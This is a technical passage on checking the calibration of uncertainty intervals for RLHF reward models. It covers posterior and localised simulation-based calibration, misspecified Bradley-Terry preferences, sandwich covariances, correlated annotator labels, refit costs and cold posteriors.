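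The paper's main demonstration is a hierarchical model with 50 groups of five observations each, where the group means come from a shared normal distribution. The model can be programmed in two equivalent ways. The centred version samples each group mean directly, while the non-centred version samples a standardised offset and multiplies it by the spread between groups. Depending on the data, either version can have a funnel-shaped posterior with a narrow neck that is hard for sampling algorithms to enter.

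Säilynoja and colleagues ran ordinary SBC on the centred and non-centred versions with 500 simulated data sets each and saw no noticeable problem. They then ran 500 iterations of posterior SBC on each of two data sets. When the standard deviation was 1.96 for the group means and 0.06 for the noise within groups, the centred version was well calibrated, but the non-centred version was miscalibrated for both the overall mean and the spread between groups. When they swapped the two standard deviations, the centred version often overestimated the spread, and the non-centred version stayed within the expected band. Ordinary SBC had averaged over too many unproblematic data sets to reveal either failure. A linear reward head with shared weights has no such funnel, but a model that gives each annotator their own weights could.

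Posterior SBC can also clear a method that ordinary SBC flags. In a model of hare and lynx populations, ordinary SBC suggested a calibration problem in the log-likelihood, while posterior SBC on historical fur-trade records found none. The problem came from combinations of parameters that the prior allowed but the records ruled out. They also slowed the computation, so ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250 iterations, while posterior SBC took 2.5 hours for 500.

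The third case is closer to deep learning. Säilynoja and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the posteriors of two models of human decision-making. Both networks did satisfactorily in ordinary SBC, but on both real data sets tried, one network was badly miscalibrated for a parameter describing how long people take to process what they see.

Posterior SBC, which concentrates on the observed data, may make a Laplace approximation look better than it is. The refit has twice as many labels as the original fit, and the approximation usually improves with more data. Säilynoja and colleagues suggest using only part of the data for the first posterior, so that the combined data set is about as large as the original.

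Posterior SBC also no longer tests the prior. If a program uses λ = 5 by mistake instead of λ = 1, the first posterior and every refit contain the same wrong prior, so they are consistent with each other and the ranks are uniform. Ordinary SBC would detect the mistake if the simulator used the correct λ. A program that always skips the same file of real labels would also pass posterior SBC. Säilynoja and colleagues think it very unlikely that a biased method would stay consistent as more data arrive, but they assume the code is correct and are concerned with failures of the algorithm. A developer who has written new fitting code should run ordinary SBC first.

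A peak that the approximation misses is harder to detect with either version of SBC. If a LoRA posterior has a second peak with different rewards, draws from a Laplace approximation around the first peak will almost never land there, so posterior SBC rarely tests it.

### Leaving the real labels out of the refit

Cai and colleagues show in *Approximate posterior recalibration* that posterior SBC makes even an exact posterior look wrong if one draws the truths from the posterior but refits to the simulated labels alone, under the original prior. This simplification is tempting because it requires almost no change to an ordinary SBC program.

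In the one-measurement example, if y = 1, the exact posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71.

1. Draw a truth θ̃ from this posterior. Over many draws, the truths average 0.5.
2. Simulate a measurement ỹ, equal to θ̃ plus noise with variance 1. These also average 0.5.
3. Compute the exact posterior for ỹ under the original prior. Its mean is ỹ/2, so these means average only 0.25.
4. Divide the error, θ̃ − ỹ/2, by the posterior standard deviation to get a z-score.

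For a calibrated posterior, the z-scores should have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is half the truth minus half the noise, so its mean is 0.25 and its variance is 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8. Dividing by the posterior standard deviation of 0.71 gives z-scores with mean 0.35 and standard deviation 0.87. The posteriors appear too low and too wide, although each is exact. The original prior has pulled the estimate towards zero twice, once for the real measurement and again for the simulated one.

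Someone who trusted this result would "recalibrate" the posterior by moving it up 0.35 standard deviations and multiplying its width by 0.87. Its mean would go from 0.5 to 0.75 and its standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61. Applying the same correction for every y would reduce the prior-averaged coverage of nominal 95% intervals from 95% to 87%. Cai and colleagues also drew truths from the prior, as in ordinary SBC, with 200 simulated data sets at a time. The correction then usually moved the exact posterior by less than 0.1 standard deviations and changed its width by less than 5%.

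| Check | Source of the true weights | Prior in the refit | Labels in the refit | Uniform ranks for an exact posterior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SBC | Prior | Original | Simulated | Yes |
| Posterior SBC | Posterior | Original | Real and simulated | Yes |
| Simplified version | Posterior | Original | Simulated | No, except in extreme cases |

In the extreme cases, the data contain either no information or perfect information about the quantity. The error shrinks as data accumulate, but the bias in the mean shrinks slowly. With 20 measurements averaging 1, the bias is still a fifth of a posterior standard deviation, while the width changes by only about 2%. The comparisons for a reward head usually determine some contrasts well and others hardly at all, so the error would vary from pair to pair.

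Cai and colleagues consider defending this correction on the grounds that it reduces the pull towards the prior, since many practitioners worry about coverage at a fixed true value and want less pull than Bayes' rule gives. Cai and colleagues are not fully convinced, because they aimed to improve approximations to Bayesian inference. The defence is also weak for reward models, because the correction narrows the intervals too.

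Cai and colleagues see more promise in hierarchical models. Suppose each of several hundred annotators has their own reward weights, drawn from a normal population whose mean and covariance the model estimates. With enough annotators, the posterior for the population is very narrow. Weights drawn for new annotators from the fitted population are then almost the same as draws from a correct prior, so refitting to their simulated labels under the estimated population is nearly ordinary SBC. If the model is right, the existing annotators' weights should also look like a sample from that population. They give no experiment to support this argument, which depends on having many annotators and doesn't help when everyone shares a single set of weights.

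Other work, including Savitsky and Gershunskaya's method (covered in a later section), keeps the posterior as the prior in both the simulation and the refit, and then adjusts the intervals.

### Checking a wider region

Posterior SBC tests a posterior that is too narrow mainly in the region where that posterior is already concentrated. Picchini (2026), in *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods*, proposes localised SBC, which draws the true parameter values from a wider distribution. The tester multiplies the standard deviations of the approximate posterior by a factor s of at least 1, then uses the resulting distribution both to draw the true values and as the prior in the refits. This is ordinary SBC with an artificial prior centred on the plausible region. If s = 1 and the starting distribution is the exact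 posterior, localised SBC is the same as posterior SBC.

For a linear reward head with a Laplace approximation, the artificial prior is normal with mean θ_MAP and covariance s²H⁻¹. The refit uses only the simulated labels, and replaces the usual penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² with

(1/(2s²)) (θ − θ_MAP)ᵀH(θ − θ_MAP).

Widening the artificial prior can make an error easier to see. In the example with 15 wins out of 20, suppose again that the code drops the weights from the Hessian. With s = 1, the artificial prior is so narrow that the simulated labels have little influence, and nominal 95% intervals have roughly 88% coverage. With s = 2, the labels have more influence, and coverage falls to about 77%.

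Picchini tested the method on models whose likelihoods are hard to compute, with factors s from 1 to 2. For ten data sets from a benchmark epidemic model, the approximation was calibrated on eight at s = 1, on six up to s = 1.5, and on none at s = 2. For a predator-prey model, it already failed the calibration check for one of three parameters at s = 1. With real data on *E. coli* bloodstream infections, it passed at every factor below 2.

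Failures at larger factors are hard to interpret. To avoid a full refit for every simulated data set, Picchini trains one local approximation for each factor and reuses it, so a failure may come from that approximation rather than from the posterior that a user would report. For one of the epidemic data sets, the reported posterior was accurate and the check passed at s = 1 but failed at 1.1. Picchini treats results at factors above 1 as a measure of robustness, and warns that passing at a larger factor doesn't offset a failure at a smaller one, since averaging over a wide region can hide an error near its centre.

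## When human labels break the assumed model

In every version of simulation-based calibration (SBC) described so far, the simulated annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If real annotators choose differently, the ranks can be uniform even though the intervals fitted to real labels are wrong. This mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the data is called misspecification.

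*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where visitors vote between two language models' answers, and the organisers rank the models by Bradley-Terry scores. Nobody knows the true scores, so the organisers tested their confidence intervals on votes simulated from the Bradley-Terry model, and coverage was close to nominal. This is good evidence that they calculate the intervals correctly, but it can't show whether real visitors vote as the model assumes.

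### What an interval should contain when the model is wrong

If no setting of the parameters reproduces how people choose, there is no true parameter for an interval to contain. The usual substitute is the pseudo-true parameter, which Hoff and Wakefield (2012) define in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* as the parameter whose distribution is closest to the real distribution. For a reward head, this is the weight vector with the lowest expected log loss on new labels, and the fit would converge to it with unlimited data. In *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023), a credible set is well calibrated if, in large samples, it contains this value at the nominal rate.

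The pseudo-true value can be far from what the user wants to know. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce these preferences, because they are intransitive. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. The pseudo-true contrast between A and B is then 0, although the log-odds of preferring A are 0.85. If annotators never compare A with C, the best fit puts A's reward 0.85 above B's and B's 0.85 above C's. It then predicts that 84% of people prefer A to C, when only 30% do.

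People's preferences are the same in both cases, and only the choice of pairs differs. Buja and colleagues describe the same dependence in linear regression, where the distribution of the inputs affects the best-fitting slopes. A developer who selects which comparisons to send to annotators may therefore change the value the intervals are meant to cover, as well as their width.

One remedy is to choose the target in advance. *Chatbot Arena* weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair, so its target is the best fit when all pairs are equally common. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) takes the log-odds for every pair and finds the Bradley-Terry scores whose differences are closest to them in squared distance. Both approaches suit comparisons of a few dozen language models with many votes each. They are harder to apply to a reward model,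 whose training data may include only one or two labels for each pair of responses.

### Why more data can lower coverage

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, study rankings in which language models act as judges. Because some judges are more consistent than others, their framework gives each judge k a discrimination parameter γₖ. Judge k prefers model i to model j with probability σ(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)), where sᵢ is model i's score, so a judge with γₖ near 0 chooses almost at random.

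They simulated labels from this model and fitted them twice, once with the judge parameters and once with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The smallest setting had 10 models, 5 judges and 1,600 to 13,000 comparisons, and the largest had 100 models, 20 judges and 40,000 to 200,000 comparisons. For each setting they generated 500 data sets and computed 95% intervals for the scores. Coverage stayed close to 95% with the judge parameters. With the ordinary model it was too low, and it fell further as the number of comparisons grew.

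Suppose two judges have discrimination parameters of 2 and 0.5, each label is equally likely to come from either, and the true contrast between two responses is 1. The first judge prefers the better response 88% of the time and the second 62%, so the pooled rate is 75%, which has log-odds of 1.11. If an analyst ignores the difference between the judges, the estimated contrast converges to 1.11. The bias of 0.11 remains even as the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels.

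| Labels | Bias divided by standard error | Coverage of the true contrast by nominal 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 93% |
| 400 | 0.9 | 85% |
| 1,600 | 1.9 | 54% |
| 6,400 | 3.7 | 4% |

The same happens with any bias that doesn't shrink as data accumulate. Quadrupling the number of labels doubles the ratio of bias to standard error, so coverage approaches zero as the dataset grows.

Whether these intervals are wrong depends on what they are meant to estimate, though. About 95% of them contain 1.11, the log-odds that a randomly chosen judge prefers the better response, and many users of a reward model would be satisfied with that quantity. Part of the shortfall that Xu and colleagues found therefore arises because they measured coverage against the scores s, whose scale depends on a convention that the γₖ have a geometric mean of 1.

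Pooling also changes more than the scale. With the same two judges, true contrasts of 1, 2 and 3 become pooled log-odds of 1.11, 1.79 and 2.28. If A beats B by a true contrast of 1 and B beats C by 2, the Bradley-Terry model requires the pooled log-odds of A over C to be 1.11 + 1.79, or 2.90, but they are 2.28. The pooled preferences therefore don't follow the model either, and an ordinary fit to all three pairs would miss their log-odds too.

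Real judges can differ by much more than these two. Xu and colleagues estimated discrimination parameters ranging from 0.05 to 3.5 in one group of eight language models.

### What the sandwich covariance repairs

The Laplace approximation uses the covariance H⁻¹, which relies on the model to say how much the labels vary. The sandwich covariance estimates that variation from the data:

H⁻¹GH⁻¹, with G = Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ and gᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)Δzᵢ.

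Here gᵢ is the gradient of the log-likelihood for comparison i, Δzᵢ is the winner's features minus the loser's, and pᵢ is the fitted probability of the winner. If the model is right and the prior is weak, G is close to H, so the sandwich is close to H⁻¹.

Bochkina (2022) explains in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* that when the model is wrong, the posterior for a large data set is still roughly normal with covariance H⁻¹. But over repeated data sets, its centre varies around the pseudo-true value with the sandwich covariance. Credible sets can therefore be either overconfident or conservative, according to *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023). Hoff and Wakefield correct the width by using the sandwich distribution of the estimate as the likelihood and combining it with a prior.

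The sandwich does not correct bias. In the example with the cycle of preferences and equally common pairs, every fitted probability is 0.5, so each comparison contributes exactly 0.25 ΔzᵢΔzᵢᵀ to both G and H. The two matrices are therefore identical apart from the prior, and the sandwich leaves the intervals unchanged even though the model is wrong about all three pairs. King and Roberts, in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, argue that when the usual and robust standard errors differ, it takes considerable optimism to assume that nothing else is biased. Freedman, in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012), points out that when the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct too.

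The sandwich covariance has a further problem for a reward head, because the comparisons leave many directions in weight space untested. In the earlier two-weight example, the posterior standard deviation for the untested feature difference (1, −1) was 1.41, all of it from the prior. The sandwich gives zero, since no gradient has any component in that direction. It measures how much the estimate would vary with new labels, and in that direction the estimate would always be zero. Replacing H⁻¹ with the sandwich throughout would therefore remove the uncertainty about feature differences that the comparisons don't test.

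### Many labels from one annotator

The sandwich is most useful when labels are correlated. Suppose a reward head has one feature, which marks the longer response, and 100 annotators each label 20 pairs. On average they choose the longer response half the time, but some like length more than others, so two labels from the same annotator have a correlation ρ of 0.1. (The annotators' individual rates then have a standard deviation of about 0.16.) With m labels per annotator, the variance of the estimate exceeds its value for independent labels by a factor of

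1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9.

The correct standard deviation is therefore 1.7 times the reported one. A nominal 95% interval that ignores the correlation extends only 1.15 correct standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so it covers the true value about 75% of the time.

The repair is to add up the gradients within each annotator before forming G:

G = Σₐ (Σᵢ gᵢ)(Σᵢ gᵢ)ᵀ,

where the inner sums run over annotator a's labels. With a weak prior, this raises the standard deviation of the contrast from 0.045 to about 0.076. The 2,000 labels are worth about 690 independent ones. More labels from the same 100 people could never be worth more than 1,000, so recruiting new annotators is a better way to narrow the intervals.

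Data sets differ greatly in how many labels they have per annotator. *Chatbot Arena* lists 338,704 conversations from 143 users in Anthropic's human-preference data, well over a thousand per user. With 1,000 labels per annotator, a correlation of 0.01 would reduce coverage to about 45%. Chatbot Arena's own data had 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, fewer than three each. If everyone contributed equally, even a correlation of 0.1 would only reduce coverage to about 93%.

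Labels can also be correlated because they concern the same prompt or responses. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark generator for language-model judges, groups its comparisons by pair when calculating sandwich errors.

### Reward models that allow annotators to differ

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model some of the differences between annotators. They multiply each reward contrast by a scale that depends on the annotator's characteristics, such as age, education and familiarity with language models. An annotator with a large scale nearly always chooses the response with the higher reward, while one with a negative scale tends to choose the response with the lower reward. They estimate the scale and the reward weights together, and their intervals allow for uncertainty in both.

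A simulation with three reward weights tested nominal 95% confidence intervals. The true values stayed the same across 2,000 simulated data sets, so the simulation measured fixed-truth coverage.

| Comparisons | Average coverage for the parameters | Coverage for four individual rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95.8% | 91.7% to 94.3% |
| 400 | 94.8% | 92.2% to 92.3% |
| 600 | 95.2% | 94.9% to 95.3% |

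With 2,000 repetitions, the standard error of a coverage rate near 95% is about half a percentage point, so the shortfall for rewards at 400 comparisons is probably real but small. The simulated annotators followed the fitted model, so the results support the mathematics and the code but don't test the assumptions about people. One assumption is that all annotators share a single reward function. They can differ in how consistently they apply it, but the model can't represent one person who cares about brevity and another who cares about detail.

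Liu, Lu and Sun also applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from 1,500 people, about 28 per person, and treated the comparisons as independent. If labels from the same person still had a correlation of 0.1 after the adjustment for personal characteristics, coverage would be roughly 70%. The actual correlation could be much lower, but they don't estimate it.

A separate problem is that the paper's interval for a reward contrast is computed by adding the variances of the two rewards, which are treated as independent because the responses come from different language models. Both rewards use the same estimated weights, so the variance should be computed from the difference between the two feature vectors, as it is for the linear head. The simulation covered only individual rewards, so it didn't test the formula for contrasts.

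### Labels that discard the strength of a preference

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* says the Bradley-Terry loss degrades calibration because it reduces preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 to the same hard label. The effect on coverage depends on how the label arises. If each label comes from one randomly chosen annotator, a pair with a preference of 0.51 gets 51% of its labels in favour of the first response. These labels carry less information than a stated probability would, but they don't bias the contrast.

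A rule that picks the winner does introduce bias. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first response, and the data set records the majority vote of five annotators. The first response is then recorded as the winner 68% of the time, so the contrast rises from 0.41 to 0.77. If an AI judge gives a probability of 0.51 and the developer rounds it to a win, the same response wins every time, and only the prior keeps the fitted contrast finite. More labels of this kind narrow the interval around the wrong value. Liu, Lu and Sun converted numerical ratings into comparisons by counting the higher-rated response as the winner, whatever the margin.

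### Checks that use the real labels

A posterior predictive check can detect many of these faults. The tester draws weights from the posterior, simulates labels for the real pairs, and compares a summary statistic of the simulated labels with the same statistic for the human labels. The statistic must be one that the fit doesn't match automatically. In the example about length, the overall share of longer responses chosen would agree well. But the model predicts a standard deviation of 0.11 between individual annotators' shares, and the real figure would be about 0.19. With 100 annotators, chance would move the predicted figure by only about 0.008.

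Other faults need different summaries. The rate at which each annotator agrees with the fitted model can show that some annotators are more consistent than others. Detecting intransitivity requires data in which people compare three responses to the same prompt in all three pairings. In the cycle described above, the model predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, and 100 labels per pair would be enough to show that the real rate is about 70%.

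Predictions on new data provide another test. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) compares the Bradley-Terry model with alternatives, including the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, which allow ties, on both their fit to observed votes and their predictions of unseen ones. A test for correlated labels should use unseen votes from people whose votes were not used to fit the model. One can divide the annotators into two groups, fit a reward head to each, and compare the difference between the two estimates of a contrast with the standard deviation that the posteriors imply. In the length example, the differences would typically be 1.7 times as large as the posteriors imply. Dividing the labels at random would reveal almost nothing, because each person's tastes would affect both halves. A single split gives only one difference per contrast, so several groups of annotators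 are better.

Comparing H⁻¹ with the sandwich covariance takes less computation because it needs no refitting. A large gap between the two suggests that the assumed model is wrong, but this check would not detect the cycle of preferences.

SBC can also help if the simulator is more realistic than the fitted model. The tester gives each simulated annotator slightly different reward weights, fits the ordinary reward head, and measures how often its intervals contain the log-odds of the average preference. This estimates only the harm from ignoring differences between annotators. The result depends on the size of those differences, which the tester can set from the spread between real annotators. None of these checks gives the true contrasts for human labels, so researchers also test intervals on artificial labellers whose rewards they know.

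## Running the checks on large neural networks

Testing intervals against known rewards means refitting the model to every simulated data set. This takes little compute for a linear reward head, but far more for the many reward models with billions of trainable weights. Large networks also cause problems that more compute would not solve.

### The cost of a coverage estimate

If the true coverage is 95%, an estimate of it from N refits has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/N), which is 2.2 percentage points with 100 refits and 0.7 with 1,000. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) estimates coverage from 200 simulated data sets and plots 95% bands around the results. Near 95% coverage, these bands extend about three percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish 95% coverage from 93%.

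A tester needs about 1,000 refits for an 80% chance of detecting that coverage is 93% instead of 95%, and about 185 to detect coverage of 90%. Larger errors need far fewer. If the posterior standard deviation is half what it should be, nominal 95% intervals have 67% coverage. A tester who runs 20 refits and flags the posterior when four or more intervals miss would catch this error about 93% of the time, and would flag a correct posterior less than 2% of the time.

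With a linear head, the language model has to run only once, to compute the features. For 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons, the stored feature differences take about 160 megabytes. Each step of the fit needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ multiplications, mostly to build the Hessian, so ten steps should take less than a minute on a modern processor, and a thousand refits should take less than a day.

Larger models take much longer to refit. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) timed the training of several kinds of reward model on 10,000 samples. The table shows their times multiplied by the number of refits.

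| Reward model | One fit | 100 refits | 1,000 refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network on stored embeddings, one CPU machine | 28 seconds | 47 minutes | 8 hours |
| GPT-2, one V100 GPU | 15 minutes | 1 day | 10 days |
| Gemma 2B with rank-8 LoRA, one V100 GPU | 79 minutes | 5.5 days | 55 days |

The V100 dates from 2017, and refits can run in parallel, so these times overstate the difficulty for a well-equipped developer. Consider a reward model with 7 billion parameters that makes one pass over 62,000 comparisons, each with two responses, where the prompt and one response together take 500 tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 1.8 hours, and 1,000 refits would need about 1,800 GPU-hours. A large AI company could easily run this many refits, but many academic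 groups could not. An ensemble of eight such models would need eight times as many GPU-hours.

Researchers who use neural posterior estimators avoid most of this computation, because a trained estimator can handle a new data set without retraining. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026), an astronomy paper, ran simulation-based calibration (SBC) on 4,999 simulated star systems with 16 parameters each. An ordinary reward model has to be retrained for each new data set. The steerable reward model of Hong and colleagues comes closest to avoiding this, because it takes example comparisons as part of its input. A tester could simulate new labels for those examples and get a new interval without retraining.

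### Different weights, same rewards

A hidden layer's 256 units can be ordered in more than 10⁵⁰⁶ ways without changing the function the network computes. If each unit outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also changes no prediction. An excellent fit can therefore have completely different weights from the network used to simulate the data.

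Suppose a reward contrast is the product of two weights, a and b, a one-dimensional version of LoRA's matrix product. Both weights have standard normal priors, and the product is almost exactly 1 according to the comparisons. The posterior then has two equally high peaks, at a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. A Laplace approximation around the first peak gives a 95% interval for a from 0.02 to 1.98, which contains only 47% of the exact posterior because half of the probability is on negative values. The interval for the contrast is still accurate if the method linearises the network, as Laplace-LoRA does. Ranking a in SBC would therefore reveal a serious error that has no effect on the rewards, while ranking the contrast would correctly reveal no error.

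### Early stopping, random seeds and small ensembles

The Laplace formula assumes that training has reached the posterior's peak, but developers often train for only a few passes through the data. In the earlier example with 15 wins out of 20, the peak is at 0.88. If training starts at zero and stops at 0.5, the Laplace interval runs from −0.32 to 1.32 and contains only a little over 80% of the exact posterior. The refits in SBC should use the same stopping rule as the real fit, because the check will miss this error if the tester trains them to convergence.

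The random seed also matters, because it determines the order of the training data and the starting values of any new weights. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models' scores for one response about who created Superman varied widely. Some of that variation could come from the undetermined constant, which cancels in contrasts.

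The Laplace approximation doesn't include variation between seeds. If the seed adds as much variance to a contrast as the posterior does, nominal 95% intervals cover the true value only about 83% of the time. Each refit should therefore use a new seed.

Ensembles do include this variation, but their small size limits the number of ranks. Five members allow only six ranks, and the range from the lowest member to the highest has a nominal rate of 4/6, or 67%. A tester who expected 95% would wrongly reject the ensemble. For K members the nominal rate is (K − 1)/(K + 1), so reaching 95% requires 39 members.

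A five-member ensemble gives the true value only six possible ranks, but these are enough to detect a large error. If the members' standard deviation is half what it should be, the true value falls outside their range in 58% of simulations instead of 33%. With 100 refits, the standard error is about five percentage points, so this 25-point difference would be obvious. But 100 refits would require training 500 models and would provide very little information about the tails of the posterior.

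### Uncertainty in the frozen layers

SBC on the last layer can't detect a problem with the frozen features, because the simulated true rewards are computed from the same features used in the fit. The ranks can be uniform even if the features omit something that people care about.

Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, measured the coverage of credible regions from neural networks. They trained a network on half of a data set, then used the other half to compute a posterior for the last-layer weights. The data came from a known curve plus normal noise. They tried two curves and four sample sizes from 1,000 to 50,000, repeating each combination 1,000 times. The credible region never contained the true curve. After they multiplied the region's radius by the natural logarithm of the sample size, a factor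 of about 7 to 11, it contained the true curve in 93% to 100% of repetitions.

The last-layer weights had a normal prior and the noise was normal, so the posterior for those weights was exact. SBC on the last layer alone should have shown no problem. The shortfall probably came mostly from the features, although the prior may have contributed. Containing a whole curve is also harder than containing one contrast, so the 0% figure would not apply to single intervals.

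Franssen and Szabó also describe an extreme case in which someone inserts a layer with a single unit just before the output. The network can still compute the same function, but its last layer now has only one weight, so the posterior can only scale the whole function up or down. In a reward model, this head would give any pair with a fitted contrast of zero an interval of zero width, but it would still pass SBC.

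To include the frozen layers in the check, the tester has to retrain them in every refit and simulate labels from rewards that the original features can't reproduce exactly. Drawing every weight from the usual prior is a poor way to get such rewards. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, drew weights for an image classifier from a standard normal prior, and each resulting classifier assigned almost all images to just a few classes. Random changes to a pretrained model's LoRA weights should give more realistic rewards. A separately trained model's rewards would also work, but the check would then measure coverage for that one set of true rewards instead of average coverage over a prior.

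### What long sampling runs found

Markov chain Monte Carlo can approximate a network's posterior without assuming that it is Gaussian. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which moves through weight space like a particle sliding over the posterior surface and, given unlimited time, samples from the exact posterior. They ran it on 512 of Google's TPU chips, mainly for a 20-layer image classifier and a small network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The image classifier needed 70,248 passes through the training data for each sample. Three chains of 290 samples each therefore took about 61 million passes, compared with a few hundred for ordinary training.

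The chains' predictions matched much more closely than their weights. Izmailov and colleagues used a standard diagnostic that compares the variance of the pooled chains with the variance within each chain, and is close to 1 when the chains match. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on images and 98% on film reviews, but very large for some individual weights. This is good evidence for testing contrasts instead of weights, because even this much sampling did not reliably estimate the distribution of every weight.

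Izmailov and colleagues then used HMC as a reference for methods that need less computation. The table shows results for the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs in ten classes. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities, averaged over images.

| Method | Same top prediction as HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 |
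| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference with independent Gaussians | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single trained network | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The ensemble was closer to the HMC reference than variational inference was, although people often describe ensembles as non-Bayesian. Both gave better-calibrated probabilities than HMC did, so a low expected calibration error is poor evidence that an approximation is close to the exact posterior.

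The reference also has weaknesses. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the same samples and found that the chains' accuracy differed by up to 8% on some kinds of corrupted image, much more than accuracy varied within a chain. The chains had probably not converged fully, even in their predictions. HMC was also less accurate than the ensemble on corrupted images overall, at 71% compared with 77%. This is a concern for reward models because a language model trained against one tends to produce responses unlike those in the reward model's training comparisons. Even an exact posterior could be a poor guide to such responses if its prior is unsuitable.

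### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues found that sharpening a network's posterior can improve its predictions. They raised the posterior density to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. The ordinary posterior has T = 1, and a posterior with T below 1 is called cold. Setting T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every observation ten times and dividing the variance of a normal prior by ten.

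On CIFAR-10, predictions improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, averaging over the posterior gave worse predictions than a single network trained normally.

Cooling a Gaussian posterior to temperature T leaves its mean unchanged and multiplies every standard deviation by √T. If the original posterior was exact, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over the prior, falls to 83% at T = 0.5, 46% at T = 0.1, 16% at T = 0.01 and less than 2% at T = 0.0001. Wenzel and colleagues' image classifier still predicted better at T = 0.0001 than at T = 1, so better predictions are not evidence that intervals have the right width.

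Researchers have proposed several explanations for the effect:

- **Inaccurate sampling.** Wenzel and colleagues used a fast sampler that works on small batches of data. On networks small enough for HMC, the two methods agreed closely, and the fast sampler also passed other accuracy checks on the larger networks. They concluded that sampling error was an unlikely cause.
- **Data augmentation.** Image classifiers often train on flipped and cropped copies of each picture, which the likelihood doesn't account for properly. Izmailov and colleagues found no cold-posterior effect once they turned augmentation off, and on film reviews T = 1 gave the best accuracy.
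- **Curated labels.** Suppose a data set keeps only the items on which three annotators agree. Three agreeing labels have the likelihood of one label cubed, so a fit that counts them once uses too little evidence, and cooling partly makes up for it. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) credits the curation hypothesis to Aitchison and notes that it explains only part of the effect.
- **An unsuitable prior.** Wenzel and colleagues suspected the normal prior but couldn't remove the effect by changing its variance.

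*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of the last three factors alone, so there may be no single cause. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect always indicates underfitting, meaning that the ordinary posterior doesn't fit the data closely enough. That claim is compatible with all three factors.

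SBC can't determine whether to cool a posterior, because it simulates data from the assumed prior and likelihood. On such data, T = 1 gives the best predictions on average, as Wenzel and colleagues confirmed with small networks. A cold posterior will therefore fail SBC even if it predicts human choices better. If cooling improves predictions on human labels, the prior or the likelihood is probably wrong, and coverage in simulation then predicts coverage on real data less reliably.

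SBC is very useful for finding accidentally cooled posteriors. Wenzel and colleagues list two published samplers with this problem. In one, a coding mistake set T to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. With n = 10,000, T is 0.01 and coverage is about 16%. A milder version could occur in reward-model code if a developer trains on each comparison in both orders and counts the two copies as separate observations. Every label then counts twice, and coverage is about 83% where the data dominate the prior.

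### Cheaper checks

A linear head allows a direct comparison with a sampled posterior. The developer fits the head to the real labels, runs HMC on the same posterior, and compares the two methods' intervals for a set of contrasts. The posterior has one peak, so HMC should be reliable, and with 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons it should take less than an hour. This check needs one data set instead of hundreds, and it tests the approximation on the real labels. For example, if the code drops the weights from the Hessian, the comparison would show that the intervals are too narrow. Like SBC on the head, the check can't detect problems caused by freezing the features. It also can't detect a mistake in the likelihood that the approximation and HMC share.

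Small stand-in models are good for finding coding errors. A three-layer network on stored embeddings has hidden units, random seeds and early stopping. Timings from Sun and colleagues suggest that refitting it 1,000 times would take about eight hours. But the size of an error may not carry over to a larger model. In Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, the best temperature fell as networks became deeper or wider, so a small model can behave well where a larger one doesn't.

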